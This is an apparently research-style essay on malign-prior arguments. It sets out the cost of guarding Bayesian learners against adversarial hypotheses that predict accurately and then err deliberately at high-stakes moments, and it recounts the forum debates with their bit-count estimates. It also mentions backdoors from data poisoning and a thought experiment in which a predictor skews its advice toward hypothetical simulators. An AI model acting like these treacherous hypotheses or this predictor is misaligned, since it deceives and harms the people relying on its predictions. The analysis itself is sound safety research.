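# The accuracy cost of making a learner robust to adversarial hypotheses in its prior

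## Background: mixtures of hypotheses, adversarial hypotheses and measures of accuracy

A Bayesian learner makes predictions using many hypotheses at once. It gives each hypothesis a weight, which is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis, and averages their predictions using these weights. As data arrive, the weights shift toward the hypotheses that predicted well. If one hypothesis is right and its starting weight was not too small, the average eventually predicts about as well as that hypothesis.

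That guarantee covers a long run of predictions and is much weaker for any single one. A hypothesis might predict well for a thousand rounds, gain belief because of its record, and then err on the one round where an error does real damage. Several researchers have proposed changes to the learner, here called guards, that limit what such hypotheses can do. Guards reduce accuracy, because a learner that relies less on hypotheses with good records will sometimes rely less on the right one. The size of this loss affects whether anyone would use a guard. A guarded system is competitive if it performs nearly as well, per unit of cost, as the best unguarded one.

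### A mixture of three hypotheses

A machine prints a 1 or a 0 each day, and a learner has three hypotheses about it. Every day, "Steady" assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 and "Coin" assigns it 0.5. "Turncoat" assigns the same probabilities as Steady through day 10, then assigns 0.1 to a 1 on day 11. The learner's prior weights, its shares of belief before any data, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. Its predicted probability of a 1 on day 1 is the mixture, the weighted average of the three hypotheses' predictions: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.74.

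Over ten days the machine prints nine 1s and one 0. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to those data. Its posterior weight is its prior weight times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the weights sum to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Likelihood of the ten days | Posterior weight | Probability of a 1 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
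| Steady | 0.50 | 0.0387 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Coin | 0.40 | 0.0010 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Turncoat | 0.10 | 0.0387 | 0.16 | 0.1 |

The mixture now gives a 1 on day 11 a probability of 0.76. Without Turncoat in the prior, it would have been 0.89. Ten days of data all but eliminated Coin but left the ratio of Steady's weight to Turncoat's at 5 to 1, because the two hypotheses made the same predictions for those days. If Steady is right and a 1 comes up on day 11, Turncoat's weight drops from 0.16 to 0.02 and it loses most of its influence, but by then the learner has already acted on the bad prediction.

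The same arithmetic works for any countable list of hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x as

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

where w(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis i and μᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to x. Updating the weights after every round leads to the same predictions. Since every term in the sum is zero or more, the mixture gives any sequence at least w(i) times the probability that hypothesis i gives it, a property that Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call dominance. Steady alone guarantees the ten days above a probability of 0.5 × 0.0387 = 0.0194, and the mixture gave them 0.0236.

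Two prior weights matter most for how much accuracy a learner loses by using a guard. The first, δ, is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The second, ε, is the total prior weight of all adversarial hypotheses, or an upper bound on that total when it is unknown.

### What makes a hypothesis adversarial

An adversarial hypothesis predicts accurately until a chosen moment and then errs to serve an aim of its own. A hypothesis can have an aim because, in the richest versions of the theory, it is a computer program, and a program can simulate agents who have preferences. Turncoat is a crude example, since its definition specifies the day of its error. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes a subtler kind, in which simulated agents work out the strategy "be good at predicting, then exert malign influence". The program's text doesn't have to mention the error, so the strategy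 does not make the program any longer.

A merely wrong hypothesis can also fit all the data so far and fail later. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 19. A learner sees that an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits, and so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). At 0, the simple function gives 0 and the cubic gives 9. If the simple function is the true one, the cubic is wrong at 0, but the location of its errors depends only on the algebra. An adversarial hypothesis errs where the error most benefits the agents behind it, so its errors coincide with high stakes. The distinction would hardly matter for a learner whose predictions never inform a decision.

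An adversarial hypothesis is part of the learner's own prior, whereas the more familiar attacks on machine learning come from outside the learner. In data poisoning, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it, an attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that it still resembles the original but changes the model's output. An adversarial hypothesis can cause trouble when neither the data nor the inputs have been tampered with, and an audit of both would then find nothing. (Poisoned data can produce similar behaviour in a trained network by planting a backdoor that stays inactive until a trigger appears.) Learning theory also considers an adversary who picks the outcomes that the learner must predict. Ebtekar and colleagues allow for this adversary in their proofs, and the basic guarantee for mixtures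 still holds.

### Where the worry came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem of adversarial hypotheses in a 2016 post titled *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior is the prior used in Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Christiano argued that because these hypotheses cover everything computable, they would include short programs that simulate whole worlds, some with inhabitants who have the motive and the means to skew predictions made elsewhere. Forum users have debated the argument ever since. The LessWrong topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, edited by abramdemski, lists restatements and simplifications alongside posts with titles such as "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign".

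No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the worry matters in practice only if real systems resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. They cite signs that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions, and networks that learned to imitate Solomonoff induction from the output of random programs. They grant that nobody knows whether the known bias toward simple networks extends to short programs in general. Sterkenburg is more sceptical of the ideal itself, because any computable rule for turning its approximations into predictions loses the universal guarantee. But a learner can face the problem without being universal. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, suggest using the class of all programs that run in linear time, which a computer can handle in principle. That class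 still includes many programs that behave well and then switch.

### Losses over a sequence of predictions

How much accuracy a learner loses by using a guard depends on how one scores its predictions. Log loss, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives 0.15, and 0.1 gives 3.3. The loss has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the learner gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. The log losses over a sequence add up to the log loss of the probability that the learner gave to the whole sequence.

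Absolute loss is the distance between the predicted probability of a 1 and the outcome, so it never exceeds 1 on a round. *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (Koolen, 2013) notes that if a learner must answer 0 or 1 and picks 1 with its stated probability, this loss equals its chance of a mistake. Absolute loss is the natural score when only right and wrong answers count, but it does not reward a learner for stating the probabilities it believes. If a 1 comes up nine times in ten, a learner that says 0.9 has an expected absolute loss of 0.18, while one that says 1 has an expected loss of 0.10.

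Some sequences are hard for every predictor, so a learner's loss means little on its own. Regret is the learner's loss minus a comparison predictor's loss on the same data. In the three-hypothesis example, the mixture's log loss over the first ten days is 5.40 bits and Steady's is 4.69, so the mixture's regret to Steady is 0.71 bits. The comparison predictor can be the true hypothesis, a predictor the designers trust, or the same learner without its guard, and a learner can have small regret to one of these and large regret to another.

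The first running case, the sequence case, applies these measures to a learner that predicts 10,000 binary rounds. The truth has prior weight δ = 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), and the adversarial hypotheses have prior weight ε = 2⁻¹⁷ (about one in 131,000). These numbers are stipulated, not estimated from a real system. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit of program would give 2⁻²⁰ to a 20-bit program, which is far too short to describe anything interesting. The ratio ε/δ = 8 matters more. Adversarial hypotheses start with eight times the weight of the truth, and they keep that advantage for as long as they predict exactly as the truth does.

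A guard can add a fixed amount to the bound on a learner's total loss, or it can add to the loss in every round. A mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂(1/δ), which is 20 bits here. A guard that halves the true hypothesis's prior weight raises this bound by one bit in total, however long the sequence runs. A guard that makes every prediction more cautious, giving a probability of 0.8 where the right one is 0.9, adds an average of 0.053 bits per round. That comes to about 530 bits over the 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. A reported loss of "0.05 bits" therefore means little unless the report specifies whether it is a total or a rate per round.

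For absolute loss, Koolen works out the best possible regret guarantee against two simple predictors, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. When the learner treats the two equally, its worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds and is about 40 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds. In this setting, no prior can give the kind of constant bound that holds for log loss.

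### Risk in an estimation problem

Often the learner must estimate a quantity instead of predicting the next symbol. The second running case, the estimation case, is about the simplest such problem. An unknown mean θ has the prior N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1. The learner estimates θ from one observation X, which equals θ plus normal noise of variance 1. The posterior is a bell curve centred on X/2 with variance 1/2, so an observation of 2 leads to an estimate of 1.

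The usual score here is squared error, and the usual summary is risk. The lecture notes *Decision Theory 1* (2025) define the risk of a procedure as its expected loss when a given parameter value is true. Risk is therefore a whole curve, with one value for every θ. Under squared error it splits into the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, a standard result that appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Theoretic Framework*. For the estimate X/2 the variance is 1/4 and the bias is −θ/2, so

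risk of X/2 at θ = 1/4 + θ²/4.

The risk is 0.25 when θ is 0 and 6.5 when θ is 5. Its average over the prior is 0.5, and no other estimate has a lower average.

The risk at θ = 5 is a problem only if values like 5 come up more often than the prior implies. The epsilon-contamination class is a common way to model this possibility. It is the set of all priors of the form (1 − ε) times a stated prior plus ε times some other distribution. With a single observation, a hypothesis cannot predict well at first and badly later, so in the estimation case the adversary is the contaminating distribution, which can be concentrated wherever it does the most harm.

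The crudest guard ignores the prior and reports X itself. Its risk is 1 at every θ, and it is minimax, meaning that no estimator has a smaller worst-case risk when θ can take any value. Its average risk under the stated prior is also 1, twice that of X/2. It does worse than X/2 whenever θ lies within about 1.73 of zero, which has a probability of 92 percent under that prior. The accuracy cost here is the additional risk in ordinary cases, accepted in order to avoid large errors in rare ones.

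This loss of accuracy shrinks as the number of observations grows. The prior N(0,1) carries as much information as one observation, so with 100 observations the average risk is 1/100 for the guard and 1/101 for the learner that uses the prior. Statisticians call this a loss of efficiency, where efficiency is a procedure's accuracy on a given amount of data relative to that of the best available procedure. The median is a well-known example. It is less affected by outliers than the mean, but when the noise is normally distributed, it needs about 157 observations to match the accuracy of the mean with 100.

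### Counting questions

A learner can also decline to predict and ask a trusted source instead. Such a round is called a query. Much of the burden of a guard that relies on queries is the time someone spends answering them, which loss figures don't include. Cohen and colleagues built a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and uses queries in this way. At each step it consults only the hypotheses whose posterior weight exceeds a threshold α, so a smaller α admits more hypotheses. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability, so it asks more often when the hypotheses disagree more.

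In their toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurant features for three clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The learner has about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made an average of 487 queries per run, or about 1.5 percent of steps, and no client ever quit. Every hypothesis was a set of probabilities that stayed fixed throughout the run, so the 1.5 percent is how often caution led the learner to query when none of its hypotheses were adversarial.

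## What a learner without any guard can lose

To measure how a guard affects accuracy, we first need to know how badly a mixture can do without one. Its total loss is small even with adversarial hypotheses in the prior, but its loss on a single important round can still be large.

### The bound on total log loss

Dominance, the property introduced in the background section, gives the bound in two steps. If μ is the true hypothesis and ξ is the mixture, then for every sequence x

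ξ(x) ≥ δ μ(x).

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/δ).

The mixture's regret to the truth is its total loss over the sequence minus the true hypothesis's total loss. This regret is at most log₂(1/δ), which is 20 bits in the sequence case, or 0.002 bits per round.

This bound does not contain ε, the weight of the adversarial hypotheses. The proof does not rely on μ being true, so the same inequality holds for every hypothesis in the prior, on every sequence, with that hypothesis's weight in place of δ.

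The regret bound requires the comparison hypothesis to have positive weight, which fails when the hypotheses form a continuum, such as coins with every possible bias. The regret then grows slowly, and a reply under *Proof idea*, a forum post that relates neural networks to Solomonoff induction, gives the standard rate as half the logarithm of the number of rounds for each adjustable parameter. For one parameter and 10,000 rounds, that is about 6.6 bits, plus a constant.

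The posterior weight of the truth is δμ(x)/ξ(x), so the regret so far, which is how much of the 20 bits the learner has already lost, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which that weight has grown. In the three-hypothesis example, Steady's weight rose from 0.5 to 0.82, which gives the 0.71 bits of regret found there. After any point, the learner can lose at most log₂(1/w) more bits, where w is the truth's weight at that point.

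The remaining loss can be far below the original bound. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of a sequence that repeats one random 512 × 512 colour image forever. The bound at the start is about 6.3 million bits, the number needed to describe the image. Once the learner has seen the image, the remaining loss is a small constant.

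### The last 3.2 bits

Suppose that, in the sequence case, the data have refuted every hypothesis except the truth and the adversarial hypotheses, whose predictions have so far matched the truth's exactly. Together, the adversarial hypotheses still have 8 times the truth's weight, so they hold 8/9 of the posterior and the truth holds 1/9. The truth's weight has grown from 2⁻²⁰ to 1/9, so the mixture has already lost 16.8 bits. It can lose at most log₂(9), or about 3.2, more bits.

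Adversarial hypotheses add almost nothing to the total loss, since without them the learner would have lost all 20 bits while refuting the ordinary hypotheses. But they delay 3.2 bits of the loss until a time that favors the adversary.

A learner that must answer 0 or 1 can choose the answer with more weight behind it. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) bounds this learner's errors when every hypothesis predicts with certainty, so that a single error refutes a hypothesis. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. The true hypothesis always keeps its weight of 1/9, so the majority can be wrong at most three times, because a fourth error would leave at most 1/16. By the same argument, the learner makes at most 20 errors over the whole sequence.

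The table shows several ways the adversarial hypotheses can use their 8/9. In each row, the mixture loses the same 3.2 bits in total. The last column is for a learner that picks each answer at random with its stated probability.

| How the adversarial hypotheses err | Probability the mixture gives the wrong answer | Errors by majority | Average errors when answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one round | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
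| In three groups, holding 51, 26 and 12 percent of the weight | 0.51 to 0.52 each time | 3 | 1.56 |
| In eight equal groups, one after another | 0.11, rising to 0.50 | 0, or 1 if the last tie goes the wrong way | 1.83 |

Splitting into ever smaller groups raises the last figure towards ln(9), about 2.2, which matches the general bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. To cause one confident error, an adversary has to use all the weight at once. Three errors are possible only if the learner is nearly undecided each time.

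When hypotheses are noisy, like Steady and Turncoat, an error reduces a hypothesis's weight without removing it. A theorem of Ray Solomonoff's covers this case. As Poland and Hutter state it in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is at most ln(1/w), or 2.2 here. On binary data, this allows a gap of 0.5 or more on about four rounds on average, or a gap of one percentage point on all 10,000 rounds.

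### One costly error

These losses are negligible when averaged over the sequence. Three errors in 10,000 rounds are 0.03 percent, and 3.2 bits are about 0.0003 bits per round. The guard in the background section that gave 0.8 where the right probability was 0.9 added about 530 bits of log loss. Measured by log loss alone, that is about 170 times the loss from the attack the guard is meant to prevent.

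This comparison gives all rounds equal weight. Suppose that the learner loses 1 unit for an error on most rounds but a million units for an error on one particular round. If all the adversarial hypotheses err on that round, the learner assigns a probability of 0.89 to the wrong answer and loses a million units. Its log loss is still within the bound, and it has still made only one error in 10,000 rounds. The error bound can guarantee only that the total loss from errors is no more than the loss from three errors at the highest stakes in the sequence.

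No general theorem fills this gap. For simple problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, statisticians can say that the error is typically about 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal prior is too broad for useful statements of this kind about particular moments. They also prove that after some histories, the universal mixture's prediction of the next symbol is badly wrong. For instance, if a fair coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, the mixture would assign a probability close to 1 to another head, although the chance of tails is still one half. That history has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it hardly affects an average. An attack by adversarial hypotheses, however, can follow a completely ordinary history.

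Some errors also change what happens next. Hutter points out that "one inattentive second in a car can have irreversible consequences". Cohen and colleagues similarly contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after each crash with one that has a single car. Only the first agent can treat a crash as one bad round among many. Regret compares two predictors on the same data, so it leaves out the harm an error does by changing the data that follow.

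Slow feedback weakens the guarantee further. If the learner predicts h rounds ahead, it may repeat an error h times before it sees the first outcome, and Hutter multiplies the error bound by h. With a delay of 100 rounds, a bound of three errors becomes a bound of 300.

### Following only the most probable hypothesis

Many learners predict using only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, instead of averaging over hypotheses. The bound for such a learner is exponentially worse than the bound for one that averages.

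When hypotheses predict with certainty, each error by this learner refutes the hypothesis it was following but may not refute any others. Hutter shows that the learner makes at most m − 1 errors if the true hypothesis has the m-th largest prior weight. Up to 1/δ hypotheses can have a weight of δ or more, so this bound grows like 1/δ, while the bound for the majority grows like log₂(1/δ). In the sequence case, 1/δ is 1,048,576 and there are only 10,000 rounds, so the learner could be wrong in every round without violating its guarantee.

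Poland and Hutter show that no better general bound is possible. Their example uses hypotheses much like Turncoat. The truth is an endless run of 1s. Each of N − 1 rivals predicts 1s until its own set round and 0s from then on, and all N hypotheses have equal prior weight. Their learner scores each possible next symbol by the best single hypothesis that predicts it. On every round up to N − 1, one rival predicts a 0 and has the same weight as the truth, so the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Its squared error grows in proportion to N. A mixture of the same hypotheses would give the 0 little probability each time, because the one rival predicting it is outweighed by all the hypotheses that have yet to switch. The mixture's total log loss is log₂(N) bits. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that the gap can also arise when every hypothesis is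 a coin with a fixed bias.

Following the single most probable hypothesis can sometimes be better than following the mixture's majority vote. When the adversarial hypotheses hold 8/9 of the weight, as above, that weight could be split among a thousand hypotheses, each lighter than the truth. The truth is then the most probable hypothesis, and a learner that follows it makes no further errors, while the mixture could still err because the adversarial hypotheses can together outvote the truth. If the weight is instead split among eight hypotheses, each as heavy as the truth, the single-hypothesis learner could make eight errors and the mixture at most three. The better choice therefore depends on how the adversarial weight is divided, which cannot be determined from the ratio ε/δ.

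This matters for trained networks because Poland and Hutter class ordinary model fitting as an approximation to the single-hypothesis method. An engineer trains one network, with some penalty for complexity, and then uses only that network. *Proof idea* sketches an argument that averaging over all settings of a network's parameters would amount to a limited form of Solomonoff induction, and it describes ordinary training as only a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of that averaging. The 20-bit bound therefore may not hold for a network trained this way.

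### An exchange about error bounds

In April 2025, commenters argued about these bounds under Cole Wyeth's LessWrong post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth (2025) had come to take the worry about adversarial hypotheses more seriously, but still guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. One commenter proposed Solomonoff induction with limits on the length and running time of programs, which has the same kind of loss bound relative to any efficient predictor among its programs. Another asked how anyone could know that the programs the learner came to rely on would have no goals of their own. The first replied that the error bounds ensured it.

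The critic replied that the bounds were "asymptotic or average-case" and so could not rule out such programs. A program with goals could predict well until a false prediction would help it most, and then make one. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why this was wrong. The defender pointed out that the bound covers the total expected error over all data points. The critic already knew that bound and replied that programs with goals would stay well below it, since they also predict very well on average.

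I think the critic is right about the main question, but "asymptotic" is a mistake here because the log loss bound holds after any finite number of rounds.

 

Hutter notes that a mixture's predictions about the entire future converge with probability one to those of the true distribution, which would leave adversarial hypotheses with no influence in the limit. But there is no general bound on how long this takes. If one hypothesis predicts 1s forever and the true one predicts n 1s followed by 0s, the data cannot distinguish them during the first n rounds, and n can be any number.

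The defender's bound limits how much damage a program with goals can do before it loses its influence. In the sequence case, the adversarial hypotheses can cause one confident error or three marginal ones. Waiting neither raises that limit nor reduces their influence. After 5,000 rounds without an error, the odds are still 8 to 1, so a good record is no evidence that the next prediction is safe.

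The critic also mentioned false predictions about options the learner is unlikely to choose, which the bound does not cover. If a learner predicts the results of two actions and takes only one, nobody observes the result of the other, and a hypothesis can be wrong about it indefinitely without losing weight. Chernov and colleagues describe a related problem with sparse feedback. A learner that finds out only whether its guess was right may have to try every possible symbol, and the error bound then becomes exponential in the complexity of the truth.

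Wyeth gives another reason to expect the threat to fade. Simulated agents would intervene around pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and the number of short descriptions is limited. For example, fewer than 1,024 moments can have a description shorter than 10 bits. Such moments become rarer over time, and a learner that passes many of them without an intervention should come to doubt that one will happen. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years and that the learner would remain exposed around important moments, when protection matters most.

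### When no guard is needed

A file compressor can do without a guard. Log loss is the length of the code needed to store the data, so a compressor that uses the mixture in the sequence case produces a file at most 20 bits (less than three bytes) longer than one that uses the true hypothesis, apart from rounding. It makes no difference which symbols the extra bits come from.

Whether a guard is worth having depends on how much worse the worst errors are than ordinary ones. Suppose a guard prevents all three possible majority errors but adds one ordinary error per hundred rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it adds 100 errors, so it is worth having only if each error it prevents would do more than about 33 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is unlikely for a learner that suggests the next word in a text message, but it could easily be true for one that controls a vehicle.

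This calculation assumes that the learner averages its hypotheses, that it soon observes the outcome of every prediction it acts on, and that an error doesn't affect later rounds. If any of these assumptions is false, three errors is no longer a safe upper limit, and a guard may be worthwhile even if no single error is especially harmful.

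## Estimating how much prior weight adversarial hypotheses hold

The sequence case assumes that ε/δ is 8. Nobody knows the ratio for a real learner. Any estimate has to come from reasoning about the prior rather than from data, because data don't change the ratio until an adversarial hypothesis makes a wrong prediction.

For the universal prior, this means comparing program lengths, since each extra bit halves a program's weight. An honest program is one that predicts as the truth does and never switches. The ratio ε/δ is roughly 2ⁿ if the shortest adversarial program is n bits shorter than the shortest honest one, and roughly 2⁻ⁿ if it is n bits longer. Because all the weights sum to at most 1, ε/δ cannot exceed 1/δ, which is about a million in the sequence case, where δ is 2⁻²⁰.

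Christiano's 2016 argument that the ratio is large has three premises, all of which critics have disputed: short programs can contain agents, some of those agents would want to influence predictors in other universes, and these agents can concentrate on the predictions that matter.

### Short programs that contain agents

Christiano expected that an abstract computer with only two to four internal states could produce a universe rich enough for life. Xu estimates the length of a program for such a universe using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The shortest known programs for the game range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the lowest figure and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 bytes for a rule that reads out one cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

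The starting pattern is the least certain part of this sum. Xu guesses that an 8 × 8 block of cells could give rise to intelligent life. The known results are more modest. One pattern of 10 cells grows forever, and a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in a related game.

Xu guesses that a learner making an important decision has seen at least a megabyte of information, so any program that still fits the data is at least a million bytes long. A thousand bytes to specify a universe with agents in it is only 0.1 percent of that length. But a thousand bytes is 8,000 bits, which reduce the adversary's weight by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ unless the honest program needs a similar number of bits for something else.

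*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system without goals of its own, argues that hidden goals make a theory longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior weight, so ten bits describing an agent would cut it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. The paper adds a second penalty, which is that effort spent planning a takeover makes the theory's other predictions less precise. It also says that the threat needs more research.

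Both penalties make sense if someone has to write the goals into the hypothesis. That may be true of the paper's own hypotheses, which are sets of causal variables with few direct links between them. It isn't true of Xu's program, which specifies only a grid and a starting pattern, not the agents' plans. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), proposes training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements such as "source S asserted X". A closer approximation does not remove any adversarial weight in the posterior, so this approach also depends on ε/δ being small.

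Agents inside a program also need to control its output. The simplest way to read a string out of the Game of Life is to start at the first step, long before any life exists. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the same difficulty applies to honest programs. A program that predicts what a person will type next by simulating our universe also has to specify where to look and when to start. Specifying a late start takes few extra bits, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

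One critic raised a harder version of this problem. A program's output has no effect on the world simulated inside it, so the inhabitants cannot learn which part of their world the program reads, or whether a given act writes a 0 or a 1. Christiano replied that they could send their message through many likely channels at once and accept that most attempts would fail. Rules that happen to record one particular camera on Earth are also extremely rare among possible rules, and Christiano thinks they are probably much rarer than rules that pick out something a civilisation deliberately made conspicuous.

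### Why agents would interfere

Agents who discover that their universe has simple laws can work out that their behaviour contributes to the universal prior. If someone elsewhere uses that prior to decide what to build or which program to run, these agents can gain resources there by skewing its predictions. The argument still holds if few civilisations try this, because a rate of one in a thousand reduces the adversarial weight by a factor of a thousand, which is only about 10 bits.

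Xu gives two reasons why agents from different civilisations might not cancel each other out, even though they want different things. First, a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so for any one version of the prior, the simplest universe with agents may have most of the influence. Second, civilisations in even 100 equally simple universes could share the gains if each interfered with a probability of 1 percent, because each would then expect a hundredth of the resources. The second argument requires every civilisation to interfere less often than it could, and Xu relies on unusual theories of cooperation to explain why they would.

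Interference would also take a lot of computation. The universal prior does not depend on running time, but the agents have other uses for their computers. Xu answers that the same simulations could serve for influencing many universes, so the computation per target may be small. This answer is weaker if the users' decisions depend on fine details of their history, because the agents would then need a very precise simulation of each target.

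In a 2024 forum question about the argument, nostalgebraist doubts that the agents could know what to do. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can only simulate people who use a practical approximation, which would favour fast programs. The agents could barely influence such an approximation, because their own program is very slow and has to simulate a whole universe before it outputs anything useful. They can influence the universal prior itself, but they cannot reason about it well.

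A commenter replied that manipulation rarely takes a full simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will win the officials' trust without simulating the government and the other nine. The argument seems right for a practical predictor with predictable habits, but it is less convincing for the universal prior itself, where nostalgebraist suspects that even a tiny approximation error could change the result completely.

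Xu mentions that the motive could also disappear if every civilisation concluded that the universal prior was unsafe, since none would then use it for decisions and there would be nothing to gain by influencing it. A single civilisation that used it anyway would restore the motive.

### Concentrating on the predictions that matter

The third premise explains how an adversarial program could be shorter than an honest one that predicts the same data. An honest program that simulates our universe must specify where in that universe the data come from. If the universe has 10²² planets, singling out one of them can take 73 bits, and the program still has to find the right camera. Agents who want to influence important decisions can consider only data that feed into such decisions, so they have to single out the camera from fewer places.

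Putting the pieces together gives a rough formula:

log₂(ε/δ) ≈ (U + L) − (A + C + log₂ M + log₂(1/p)).

U is the number of bits needed to specify the laws and starting conditions of our universe, and L is the number needed to locate the data within it. A is the number of bits needed to specify the agents' universe, and C is the number needed to specify the output channel they control. M is the number of data streams they imitate, and p is the fraction of such civilisations that try.

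Suppose the two universes are equally simple, so U and A cancel. Let C be 40 bits, M about a trillion (40 bits) and p one in a thousand (10 bits). If locating the data takes 150 bits, the adversary is 60 bits shorter and ε/δ is 2⁶⁰. If locating the data takes 80 bits, the adversary is 10 bits longer and ε/δ is about 1/1,000. These inputs are invented, but they show that a modest change in one of them can turn a negligible threat into an overwhelming one.

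Xu estimates how far the agents could narrow their targets. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so each language gives a different version of the universal prior. The agents gain most where the users' language gives the agents' universe an especially short description. Xu guesses that this is true for between one universe in a million and one in a billion, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the agents save 30 to 40 bits.

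The critic who raised the problem of the output channel replied that an honest program could save bits in the same way. If "data that important decisions depend on" has a short description, a program can use that description directly, without containing agents that could turn treacherous. The critic estimated that this would take about 30 bits. The estimates for the adversarial route totalled 96 bits: 18 for agents to arise, 18 for the output not to have started too early, 40 for guessing the channel, 15 for choosing to imitate important data and 5 for choosing to deceive.

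These figures give the honest program a 66-bit advantage, but the critic's ranges were wide. Guessing the channel alone could take from 18 to 150 bits. With every adversarial estimate at the low end of its range and the honest estimate at the high end, the adversary has a 53-bit advantage. Christiano also disputed the central figures. The last two steps total 20 bits, which means that only one civilisation in a million would attempt the attack, a fraction Christiano found surprisingly low. Christiano also thought it far easier to describe a pattern that a civilisation could make on purpose than to describe an important prediction.

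The number of bits needed to locate the data changed Wyeth's mind in 2025. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine; they could just as well come from inside a star. An honest program must therefore use bits to specify a fact that any user of the prior would take for granted, while simulators who care only about decision-makers need almost no bits for it. Wyeth concluded that the argument depends on whether the simulators' laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet and its predictor. Wyeth couldn't say which takes more, but doubted that the physics could take many more.

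Wyeth's remaining doubt is that many conditions must hold for the simulators to succeed. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, since pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. They must have a great deal of computing power and care about what happens in other universes. Our universe must be computable, preferably by a short program, since a longer one would require them to run far more simulations to include it. The learner must also be able to reason about the simulators. Several of these conditions could fail together, so multiplying their individual probabilities would be misleading.

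### Versions without the universal prior

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the malign-prior argument without short programs. People ask an honest, highly intelligent predictor whether their president will, in ten years, approve of a decision to fight an alien civilisation or give in to its demands. The predictor reasons that simulating a lone predictor at a pivotal moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated moments of this kind for each real one. It then works out what the likely simulators want. If they favour the aliens, they will reward a prediction that favours surrender, so the predictor recommends surrender.

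The predictor in this story can be accurate from its own perspective, because most of its copies really would observe what it predicts. Matolcsi argues that people asked it for probabilities when they needed expected values. A decision in the real universe affects far more than the same decision in a small simulation, so the real case should count for more even if it is improbable. Simulators cannot change that by running more copies, unless the copies have a lot at stake.

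Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, also thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction. In a review posted under Xu's article, Kosoy names three conditions for the problem: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what other civilisations would want. Any powerful learner needs the first. Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent confident in such reasoning. Kosoy answered that such confidence might be justified if the simulation hypothesis correctly predicted physical constants that no other theory could explain.

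Some writers who accept the argument still doubt that it is urgent. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Matolcsi concedes that it probably doesn't matter in the real world in the intermediate term, because a truthful predictor is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. A designer who agrees could treat ε as small for now, but would need to reconsider once a learner could reason about its possible simulators.

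### Estimates of the ratio

The most direct argument over the size of ε/δ took place in 2021, in the comments on Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the imitation learner described in the background section. Christiano assigned "significant probability" to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. Since the ratio cannot exceed 1/δ, a ratio that large requires the truth to have a prior weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

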